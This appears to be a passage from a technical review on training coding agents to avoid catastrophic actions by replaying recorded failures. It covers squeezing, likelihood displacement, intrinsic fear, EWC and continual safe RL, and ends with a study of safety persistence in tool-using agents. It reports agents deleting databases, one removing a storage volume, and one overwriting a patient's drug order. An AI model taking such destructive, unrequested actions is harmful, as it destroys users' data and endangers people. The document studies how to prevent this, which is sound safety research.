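A policy's action probabilities sum to one, so when replay makes a recorded deletion less likely, other actions become more likely. The result is better than the developer hoped if the probability moves to asking for confirmation, but the agent may be no safer than before if it moves to another way of destroying the data.

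### A four-token example

Suppose the coding agent's next token decides between four actions: asking the user, making a backup, truncating the tables (which empties them but leaves the database in place) and dropping the database. The recordings contain only drops. Let h be the strength of one replay, which combines the learning rate and the loss weight. A step that lowers the log-probability of the drop changes the four logits by

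$$\Delta z_{\text{drop}}=-h\,(1-p_{\text{drop}}),\qquad \Delta z_k=+h\,p_k\quad\text{for each other action }k$$

Each alternative's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has. But an action whose logit rises can still lose probability, because the softmax function divides by a total that has also grown. An action gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average. When one action holds nearly all the probability, that average is close to the action's own rise, so the other actions lose probability.

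The table shows one replay with h = 1 for three policies. A real update is much smaller, but repeated small updates move the probabilities in the same directions.

| Action | All equally likely | Asking favoured | Truncating favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 25% → 29.7% | 90% → 95.7% | 6% → 2.8% |
| Make a backup | 25% → 29.7% | 6% → 2.8% | 3% → 1.3% |
| Truncate the tables | 25% → 29.7% | 3% → 1.3% | 90% → 95.7% |
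| Drop the database | 25% → 10.9% | 1% → 0.16% | 1% → 0.16% |

In the middle column, the probability of the drop falls by less than one percentage point, but the probability of asking rises by almost six. The rest of that increase comes from backups and truncation, which the recording doesn't include. This side effect is welcome here, but in the last column the same recording makes the agent more likely to empty the tables and less likely to ask.

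The effect barely weakens when the drop is already very unlikely. If the drop starts at one in a million, a push with h = 1 still lifts the favoured action from 90% to more than 95%. If the loss is weighted by the importance ratio, however, a drop that has become ten thousand times less likely since it was recorded gets a push of only h = 0.0001, and the favoured action gains less than a thousandth of a percentage point. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the matching formula for training that directly minimises the penalised token's probability. Each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its own probability times the penalised token's probability. The danger is therefore greatest with losses that keep pushing hard on an action the policy has already suppressed.

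### The squeezing effect in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a classifier with a softmax output, penalising one label always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other label. The remaining labels all gain equally if the distribution is flat and all lose if it is sharply peaked. The losses tend to be larger when the penalised label was already improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these cases in a small softmax model with up to 1,000 classes.

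Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs written by other models or people. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses outside the training data, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses, answers to other questions and random sentences.

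Nearly everything Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including the preferred responses. The lost probability went to tokens the model already favoured. The researchers took the most likely token at each position and measured the log-probability of the resulting sequence, which rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). Ordinary supervised training had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and the two researchers suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why models sometimes degenerate into repeating phrases after preference training.

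Their remedy is awkward for catastrophic actions. Before DPO, they trained the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO penalized them. This weakened the squeezing effect. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. In ordinary preference data, the rejected response is often a decent answer, so briefly training the model to imitate it does little harm, but using the same method on deletion logs would first train the agent to delete databases.

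DPO has some built-in protection, since it gives a pair of responses less weight as the model separates them. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, argues that this damping is often too weak for "easy" negatives, which the model already rejects. DPO's weight shrinks slowly when β is small, which fits that claim.

### Old negatives meet sharper policies

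Both conditions that worsen squeezing become more likely as a replayed recording gets older. The first training stage has usually made the recorded action improbable. The policy may also have become more peaked, since training on a narrow set of tasks often concentrates probability on a few actions. Ren and Sutherland found that longer supervised training before DPO made the model's predictions more peaked and the squeezing stronger.

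The result of a late replay thus depends less on the recording than on what the policy now favours in the recorded situation. A developer can easily check this by placing the current agent in that situation and sampling its actions. Squeezing will reinforce a safe habit if the agent usually asks for confirmation, but if it usually chooses another destructive command, a negative example alone is unsuitable because squeezing would reinforce that command.

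Pairing the negative with a safe alternative shifts probability towards that alternative. Suppose the policy that favours truncation is trained to prefer asking over dropping, again with strength 1. Because both tokens answer the same situation, the logit for asking rises by 1, the logit for dropping falls by 1, and the side effects on the other logits cancel. Asking rises from 6% to 14.9% and truncation falls from 90% to 82.1%, whereas training on the negative alone had cut asking to 2.8%. Ren and Sutherland note the same cancellation for identical contexts. When two longer responses are compared, their contexts differ after the first token on which they diverge, and squeezing can return.

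### When the preferred response loses probability too

The four-token example assumes that each logit can change independently. In a language model, each token's logit is the dot product of an internal vector for the context and a vector for the token, and similar tokens have similar vectors. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show that this structure alone can make the preferred response less likely, even while its lead over the rejected one grows. They call this likelihood displacement, which is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good and catastrophic if it moves to ones with the opposite meaning.

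Their simplest test used one prompt at a time and single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

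This happens because training on a pair moves the model along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of their shared meaning. The remaining vector can point towards tokens that are mostly unrelated to either word or mean the opposite.

The test closest to safety replay used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses to every unsafe prompt, marked refusals as better than non-refusals, and used a reward model to break ties. They trained each model with DPO on these pairs to increase refusals. The refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals,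 so training mostly pushed down one refusal in favour of another.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'} h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k} h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and each h is the model's internal vector just before it predicts the next token. The first term grows as the two responses' summed vectors align, and the second subtracts the preferred response's similarity to itself. A higher score means a more similar pair. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

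On general preference data, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs, each set at a different score level. Preferred responses gained probability when scores were low and lost more of it as scores rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss, so a developer cannot rely on it to find the harmful pairs.

For the refusal data, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on these pairs no longer reduced refusals, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on responses written by a variety of other models and labelled by people caused no displacement either. Two distinct off-policy responses can therefore be safer to train on than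 two near-identical refusals from the current model.

A request for confirmation and a database deletion look distinct, but the preferred and rejected responses in agent logs can be less so. Two commands that differ only in whether they name the staging or the production database may have very similar internal vectors. Razin and colleagues also found that pairs with high scores often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one, and a preferred one-line question paired with a rejected fifty-command log fits this pattern. Cutting both responses down to the point where they diverge would probably help, though the experiments did not cover agents. A developer who replays safety preference pairs should also track the preferred response's own probability, because both responses can become less likely while the gap between them grows.

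### Negative gradients in reinforcement learning

Later work has looked for the same problems in GRPO, where the negatives are fresh. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters each write eight answers to a mathematics question. They applied a single update, measured the change in the correct answers' log-probability, and reset the model before the next question. Some correct answers barely gained probability and others lost it. Removing the penalties on wrong answers made the gains substantially larger, and for many questions several times as large.

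The worst cases involved wrong answers that were nearly right, or right answers in the wrong format, which fits the account of similar pairs. But dropping the negatives altogether lowered average performance by 1.3% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Deng and colleagues got better results by reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most harmed correct answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use tools and finds that the harm is greater when wrong responses resemble correct ones or when the model gives the wrong responses low probability. A replayed deletion often meets the second condition.

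The broader claim that reinforcement learning squeezes probability into already likely outputs has less direct support. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the chance of finding at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell below the original model's. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the same measure, with 128 attempts, did not rise steadily during training, which they attribute to squeezing. However, rewarding the answers a model already finds most often would also narrow its range, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the loss to this. Neither result isolates the effect of negative examples.

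In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that when failures outnumber successes, the freed probability instead scatters across the vocabulary and the policy becomes more random. The two accounts are compatible if they concern different mistakes. Penalising a rare disaster sharpens the distribution, but on a hard task the common answer is often wrong, and penalising it flattens the distribution. In the four-token example, a push with h = 1 against an action at 90% lowers it to 88.6% and raises all three others. Shi and colleagues tripled the weight on successful attempts. Like adding a safe alternative to a replayed negative, this is meant to direct the freed probability towards something useful.

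The choice of which tokens to penalise also matters. Most of a deletion log consists of harmless steps such as listing files and reading errors, and penalising the whole log discourages those too. In mathematics, Pei and colleagues addressed this problem by prompting a copy of the model to reason carelessly, then penalising only the tokens that this prompt made more likely. Shi and colleagues instead left out of the penalty any steps that a failed attempt shared with its corrected version. For deletion logs, the second approach would penalise only the commands from the fatal decision onwards.

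### Whether equivalent actions become less likely

An agent that has learned not to issue a drop command may still be able to truncate the tables, delete the files underneath them or remove the storage volume through a cloud provider's interface. The PocketOS agent destroyed its data by removing the volume. Squeezing raises the probability of an equivalent action if the policy already favours that action, but shared weights tend to lower the probability if the network represents the action similarly to the drop command.

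Ren and Sutherland's rephrasings give some evidence on the second effect. During DPO, the rejected responses lost probability fastest, and their rephrasings lost it more slowly. Squeezing was lowering the probability of almost everything, so the rephrasings' decline alone is weak evidence that the penalty spread to them. But rephrasings of the rejected responses also fell faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, and neither set appeared in training, so part of the penalty did carry over to new wordings.

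The actions a network treats as similar may not be the ones with similar consequences. In the same researchers' supervised experiments, ChatGPT's responses all strongly affected one another, regardless of how much their meanings differed. Conversely, a drop command and a call to a cloud interface may have the same consequences but share almost no words.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, measured this kind of carry-over in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They applied one update to a single action in a single situation and recorded how the probabilities of actions in other situations changed. The update had the strongest effect on the same action in a different situation. Suppressing a drop command in one project should therefore suppress it in another project more reliably than it suppresses a different command.

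The same coupling can make bad actions more likely. As GRPO training went on, the agent assigned more probability to some flawed actions, such as pointless repetition, even though repetition was more common in failed attempts. Liu and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with three actions, that squeezing alone cannot explain this, because the good action should still become more likely relative to the flawed ones. They attribute the effect to updates that reward good actions in similar contexts.

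Liu and colleagues also give a formula for the weak correction that a rare mistake receives in on-policy training. If the policy takes a flawed action with probability q, and the action adds r to the risk of failure, its expected advantage is −rq(1 − q). Below q = 0.5, the penalty grows as the action becomes more likely, so they call that range safe. That may be reasonable for repetition, but even a 1% probability of a deletion is a disaster. They reduced the coupling by also training the agent to judge whether actions were good or bad, which pushes its internal representations of good and bad actions apart. Stored negatives could supply labelled examples for this training.

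*ANCORA* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a model to learn narrowly from a few negative examples. If the sample included every invalid output, GRPO would spread its penalty evenly over all of them. A small sample concentrates the penalty on the outputs that happened to appear, and over many steps the policy learns to avoid those in particular. Fresh sampling at least changes the examples from batch to batch, whereas a fixed archive of deletion logs repeats the same ones.

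*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) offers a looser comparison, since it suppresses tool calls by altering a model's internal activity while it runs, without any training. An intervention derived from Markdown calls removed 63.9% of JSON calls with almost no change in accuracy, but one derived from JSON calls removed only 15.5% of Markdown calls. If trained prohibitions transfer this unevenly, a developer would need to test each tool and command format separately, using destructive commands that are absent from the replayed logs.

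## Experiments in small environments: agents that forget disasters they no longer meet

In small control problems, researchers can train an agent for millions of steps, count every disaster, and watch what happens when training continues after the agent has learned to avoid a disaster and no longer meets it. Lipton and colleagues studied this in a paper first released in 2016 and revised in 2018. Their agents returned to the disasters. A separate danger classifier prevented this on the simplest tasks, but a brief attempt at replaying the disasters did not help.

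### An agent that falls off the same hill again

Lipton and colleagues designed a task called Adventure Seeker to expose forgetting. A player stands at a position s, between 0 and 1, on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each turn she moves left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to s. If she goes past either end, she falls off and the episode ends. The best strategy is to climb until she is near the right edge and step back whenever she gets too close to it.

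The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores its experience in a buffer and trains on random samples, moving each estimate towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. If the episode has ended, the target is r alone.

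The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. As training continued, it began moving right from every position and fell again. The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN kept failing at a constant rate.

A DQN already replays old experience, but ordinary replay does not prevent this kind of forgetting. If the buffer holds only recent experience, the falls drop out of it once the agent stops falling, and even a very large penalty for falling then has no effect. If the buffer keeps everything, the falls make up a shrinking share of it. For example, if the agent fell 100 times early in training and the buffer has since grown to a million steps, a batch of 32 contains a fall about once in 300 updates. Nearly all the other samples teach the network that higher is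 better, and very few correct the network if it extends that pattern past the edge.

### A separate classifier for approaching danger

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network, F, that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps, where k is the "fear radius". When an episode ends in catastrophe, its last k states go into a danger buffer and its earlier states into a safe buffer. After every turn, F trains on a batch that is half danger states and half safe ones. Catastrophes are rare enough for the agent to keep every danger state, so the share of danger states in F's training never shrinks.

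The classifier then changes the DQN's target to

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. Any update whose next state looks dangerous now carries a penalty, whether or not the batch contains a catastrophe.

Such a penalty could make the agent too cautious, so the researchers proved a limit on the lost reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the classifier is perfect, and the best policy without the penalty spends a fraction ε of its time in danger states. The best policy with the penalty then earns at most λε less reward per step on average, not counting the penalties themselves. This is because the penalty lowers the original policy's average reward by at most λε, and the new policy does at least as well when penalties are counted. Removing the penalties can only raise the new policy's average reward.

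The limit is weaker at λ = 40, the value for Adventure Seeker. If the best policy spends 2.5% of its time in danger, λε equals 1, which is the largest possible reward, so the result guarantees nothing. The best policy may well exceed 2.5%, because the best place to stand on the hill is close to the edge. In practice the loss is small, because standing five steps further down lowers the reward by only about 0.05 per turn.

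Real classifiers make mistakes, but a second theorem shows that the harm from these mistakes shrinks with more training examples. An appendix adds an error term for a changing policy, which grows as the states the agent visits now differ more from those it visited when it collected the examples. Old recordings of danger would have the same weakness. Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states also exaggerates the risk. If 1% of the states an agent visits are dangerous, a state equally common in both buffers gets a score of 0.5, although its true risk is 1%.

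On Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of five steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a shorter radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the classifier signalled danger only in the five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to recover. In the successful runs, it often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have worked as an early warning.

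The researchers also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three. The agent with intrinsic fear died less often than the plain DQN in Asteroids but about as often in Seaquest, possibly because it was trading lives for points. In Freeway, the plain DQN never scored within the time limit, so the improvement there came from faster learning and is not evidence about forgetting.

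### Why replaying the disasters may have failed

Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often when they updated the DQN. This did not improve on the plain DQN, and they suggest that the agent needs the notion of a danger zone. They describe the comparison in only two sentences, with no figures, and do not report how often they sampled the catastrophes, how long they kept them, or whether they added a penalty to them. The result is some evidence against replaying catastrophes, but it does not rule it out, because a different version might have worked.

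Intrinsic fear also relies on replay, since half of the classifier's training data consists of old danger states. The two methods use old disasters to train different networks, which could matter for several reasons.

One difference between the methods is how much of the approach to the disaster they cover. A player a few steps from the edge can still turn back, so an accurate DQN gives nearly the same value to moving left and moving right there. She loses all her future reward by moving right only in the last step or two. Replaying the fall corrects the estimate for that final move, but a small error in the network can erase a distinction that covers so few steps. A penalty of up to 40 on each of the last five steps is much harder to erase.

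Replayed disasters in a DQN can also interfere with ordinary experience, because both train the same weights. The danger classifier has its own weights, which the task reward never trains. Its labels are also fixed, so a state that came just before a fall stays in the danger buffer however the policy changes. In the DQN, the targets for the steps leading up to the fall depend on the network's own changing estimates.

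A danger zone only helps if disasters develop gradually. Lipton and colleagues point out that a car cannot be parked one second and underwater the next, and that if every state could lead directly to every other, all states would be dangerous. A coding agent, however, can go from listing files to deleting a storage volume in one command. A classifier would have to detect earlier signs, such as the agent finding an access token with broad permissions, and it would then also penalise legitimate uses of such tokens.

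Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, used a classifier that learned from prepared recordings rather than the agent's own deaths, which is closer to learning from other agents' deletion logs. Their agent had to find a goal in a simulated street scene where a fatal step ended the episode without any penalty. The classifier had 38 short recordings of an agent approaching the danger and 38 of it moving elsewhere. It compared the agent's last few views with these recordings and applied a penalty when they resembled the danger more than a set threshold.

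An agent trained with plain PPO survived for an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150. The penalty raised this to 129 steps at a low threshold and 135 at a middle one, but lowered it to 108 at a high one. All the agents earned almost no task reward, so the experiment cannot show whether using recorded dangers keeps an agent safe while it does useful work. An earlier method that compared single images instead of sequences cut survival to 61 steps. Its classifier classified everything as dangerous and so applied a small penalty all the time, which meant the agent did best by dying quickly.

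### Replaying whole tasks with CLEAR

Rolnick and colleagues used replay to preserve skills rather than prohibitions. Their method, CLEAR, builds on IMPALA, an off-policy algorithm that uses truncated importance ratios to correct for samples from earlier policies. CLEAR adds an imitation term, known as cloning, that pulls the network's current action probabilities towards those it had when the experience was recorded.

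Rolnick and colleagues trained agents in a repeating cycle on three tasks from DMLab, a set of first-person 3D environments. CLEAR greatly reduced forgetting, and they report that it outperformed earlier methods, without information about which task the agent was on. Chen notes in a blog summary of the paper that CLEAR did about as well as training a separate network for each task or training one network on all three at once.

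The balance between new and replayed data made little difference to these results, and CLEAR remained just as effective when the size of the buffer was severely limited. To test whether replay made the agent slower to learn anything new, the researchers introduced an unfamiliar task at later and later points in training. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that CLEAR learned the new task at a similar rate each time.

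This is encouraging for a developer who can store only a few hundred logs, but the experiments measured average reward, which can stay almost unchanged while the probability of a rare disaster rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A skill is also easier to rehearse than a prohibition, because stored experience of a skill contains the behaviour the developer wants.

The cloning term could still help preserve a prohibition if the recordings came from the agent after its safety training. In a situation where the agent could have deleted the database but almost never did, cloning would pull the probability of deletion back down towards its recorded level. This pull would be weak while deletion is still rare, because in each replayed situation its effect on the deletion's logit is proportional to the gap between the current and recorded probabilities, which is then tiny. With the drift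 and replay strength of the earlier toy model, the probability of deletion would settle at about 2%, the same as with unlikelihood training.

### Elastic weight consolidation and rare actions

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to an earlier task, comes from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). After the agent has learned task A, training on task B minimises

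$$L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,d_i^{\,2},\qquad F_i\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \ln\pi_A(a_n\mid s_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on task B, $d_i$ is how far the weight $\theta_i$ has moved since the end of task A, $\pi_A$ is the policy at that point, and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ is an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the probabilities of the agent's actions. The estimate uses N situations and actions from task A. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its value at the end of task A, and pulls harder on the more important weights.

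Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, found that EWC significantly reduced forgetting on altered images of handwritten digits but slightly slowed learning on new tasks. The original paper also applied EWC to Atari games. But *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* notes that, besides EWC, the complete Atari system relied on scheduled blocks of each game, a way to recognise the current game, and separate replay buffers.

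The importance estimate is very small for a catastrophic action that the agent rarely takes, so it does little to keep that action rare. Suppose a single logit controls whether the agent deletes the database, with probability p, or does something else. The Fisher information of that logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.000001 when p is one in a million. The penalty for changing the logit is therefore about 250,000 times weaker in the second case.

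Raising the deletion's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand moves the logit by about 6.9. With λ = 10, the penalty for this is about 0.0002, compared with about 60 for the same movement in an action that started at a probability of one half. The estimate is even worse if it comes from ordinary episodes without deletions, because each action in them contributes only p², or one in a trillion.

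In a real network, the weights that suppress deletion also affect other behaviour, so EWC may protect them because that behaviour depends on them. A developer could also estimate the weights' importance from the stored deletion logs. Each recorded deletion would then contribute (1 − p)², which is close to one, so EWC would strongly penalise changes to those weights. Stored negatives could therefore be useful even to a developer who never replays them, and the same may apply to methods that keep a language model close to an earlier version.

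### What EWC and replay did to safety costs

Most studies of forgetting measure lost reward. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) also measured safety violations in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*. They trained simulated robots to run as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps, a robot either lost one or two legs or got them back. Each time step above the speed limit added to the robot's safety cost.

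The researchers compared PPO with EWC against constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the safety limit into every policy update. On the undamaged version of a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, CPO kept the safety cost to 787 but lost 47% of its reward between visits. PPO with EWC lost only 26%, but its safety cost was 25,044, because EWC had preserved the behaviour the agent had learned from a reward that favoured speed. When they subtracted five times the safety cost from the reward, a method they call Safe EWC, the cost fell to 680 and the loss of reward to 20%.

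*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extended this comparison to more methods, including replay. The replay agent kept its last five million experiences and trained on equal amounts of old and new data. It used PPO instead of IMPALA and left out CLEAR's cloning term. The table gives the main results for HalfCheetah, averaged over all versions of the robot and five runs. Forgetting is the drop in reward when a version of the robot returns, relative to the rise in reward during learning.

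| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| CPPO-PID, another constrained method | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

Replay produced the least forgetting, and its safety cost was 91% lower than that of plain PPO. But its final reward was also 76% lower, and Coursey and colleagues attribute the low cost largely to this poor learning. A robot that barely runs rarely exceeds the speed limit. The cost also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,182 around a mean of 667. This experiment therefore does not show that replay preserved safe behaviour.

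PPO may explain part of the poor learning. PPO's clipping discards samples whose probabilities have changed too much, and Le Roux and colleagues saw PPO make little progress on old mathematics solutions for this reason. If the same happened here, much of the replayed half of each batch contributed nothing. The researchers also used settings tuned for plain PPO. In the two other environments, which have larger state descriptions, the replay agent ran out of memory. A developer who stores only a few hundred deletion logs would not have that problem.

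Cost-Fisher EWC is meant to make EWC selective. It reduces each weight's estimated importance in proportion to the safety cost of the actions used in the estimate, so the network can overwrite unsafe habits more easily. The safety cost barely fell. Making an unsafe habit easier to overwrite does not give the agent an incentive to drop it, especially if the reward still favours speed.

Moving Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the loss raised the safety cost from 393 to 6,423. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak there compared with the other terms. But the reward, forgetting and safety cost all match those of ordinary EWC to the last digit, which would happen if the penalty had no effect on the gradient. The simulator returns the safety cost as a number, and adding it to the loss as a constant does not change the gradient. The reward version works because PPO multiplies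 the reward by the gradient of the action's log-probability. Similarly, recording in a stored negative how much harm a deletion did has no effect unless the loss connects that harm to the probability of the deletion.

The third environment in the 2026 benchmark had a robot arm close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. When the task changed from the tap to the button, the CPO agent tipped the mug much more often for a while, although the safety rule stayed the same. That first time, it may not yet have known how to push a button safely. The same temporary increase occurred when it returned to the button task later, which is better evidence of forgetting.

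Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. Its safety cost was low partly because it did little, as with the replay agent on HalfCheetah. Measuring a coding agent's deletions without measuring how much work it completes could mislead a developer in the same way.

Unlike in the database example, the hazard in these benchmarks is present in every task, so an agent can break the rule and be penalized throughout training. The benchmarks' forgetting scores also measure lost reward rather than lost caution. They can show how methods trade safety against performance, but they do not test whether an agent still follows a rule that never comes up in later training.

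### When the learned constraint is forgotten

In Peng and Billard (2024), *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, forgetting occurs in the network that represents the safety rule. The method uses expert demonstrations to infer which states a robot must avoid. It assumes that a trajectory that earns more reward than the expert's probably broke a rule the expert was following. A classifier therefore learns to separate the states on the expert's trajectories from those on the robot's high-reward ones. The robot then learns a new policy that avoids the forbidden states found so far, and the process repeats.

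This creates the same problem as in Adventure Seeker. Once the robot avoids a forbidden area, it no longer produces data there, and later updates can make the classifier treat the area as safe again. Peng and Billard call this constraint forgetting. The forgetting gets worse when the robot's path almost matches the expert's, because the classifier then receives opposite labels for nearly the same states. In one run of an earlier method, the classifier had identified most of an obstacle by the 18th iteration. By the 26th it had forgotten part of the obstacle, and by the 30th the robot was moving into the forbidden area again.

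Their remedy, constraint memory replay, saves some of the forbidden states from every iteration and includes them in all later training. It keeps only the states that the classifier rates most likely to be forbidden, between a fifth and a half of them depending on the task. The researchers found this better than saving whole trajectories, because trajectories also contain many harmless states, which can make the forbidden area too large.

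The experiments used three simulated tasks, with five runs each. Replay made the learned constraints more accurate, most clearly in a task with an irregular obstacle, where accuracy without replay kept oscillating after about two million steps. Replay made little difference in a task with a single straight wall, probably because such a simple boundary is hard to forget.

Constraint memory replay and intrinsic fear both use replay to train a classifier, and the old examples keep their labels when the policy changes. This avoids the shrinking importance ratios and clipping that affect replay in policy-gradient training. But the labels can be wrong. In Peng and Billard's method they are the classifier's own predictions, so replay may also preserve an early mistake. A developer with real deletion logs has more reliable labels, but still has to decide which commands in each log were dangerous.

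### From small agents to language models

The main advantage of these environments is that researchers can keep training an agent long after it first seems safe. In Adventure Seeker, a test soon after the DQN learned to stay on the hill would have missed its later collapse. A developer checking a coding agent would likewise need to measure deletions repeatedly during a long second stage, in situations where the agent could delete something.

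The rate of forgetting carries over less easily to language models. These agents started with random weights and learned about disasters only from training in that environment. A language model's pretraining data includes text about lost databases and the value of backups, and this knowledge may help the model keep avoiding a prohibited action when the batch contains no recorded disasters. A classifier that recognises the edge of a hill also needs to monitor only one number, while a coding agent can cause the same harm in many ways.

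## How much safety is lost when nothing is replayed: sequential training of language models and agents

Published experiments on language models differ widely in how much safety later training removes without replay. In Plaut's study, tool-using agents kept 84% of the safety gained in one stage of training after a second stage that aimed only at helpfulness. Other studies found that ordinary task training made agents much more likely to carry out harmful requests.

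### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, another simulates the result of each tool call, and an evaluator model scores the finished episode from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave room for an accident, so the benchmark is closer to the database example than to a test of whether a model refuses to help a criminal. In one task, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete files to free as much space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it should keep important files.

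The experiment started with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. All four scored poorly on safety from the start because they usually acted at the first opportunity. When a user asked for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much, Qwen guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order. Plaut had expected the models to behave safely at first and get worse with helpfulness training. Since they didn't start out safe, Plaut trained them to be careful before testing whether they stayed careful.

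To build the training data, Plaut had 27 models attempt every task and paired attempts at the same task whose safety scores differed by at least two points. Plaut then trained the four models on these pairs with DPO. The second stage used pairs that differed in helpfulness. Both stages used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train a much smaller set of added ones. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing, and no trained model was scored by the evaluator used to choose its training pairs.

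Nearly all of this data was off-policy. Three of the four models had each contributed one twenty-seventh of the attempts, and NeMo had contributed none. NeMo's average safety score still rose from 1.38 to 2.39 with β = 0.05, the setting that allowed larger changes. Recordings of other agents' mistakes can therefore help teach an agent caution on new tasks, at least when each mistake comes with a better attempt.

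Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived with a persistence score:

$$\text{Persist}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

S stands for safety training alone, H for helpfulness training alone, and S,H for safety training followed by helpfulness training. A score of 1 means the helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and a score of 0 means the model ended up as unsafe as if it had trained only on helpfulness. The table averages the published scores for β = 0.05 over the four models and both evaluators.

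| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |

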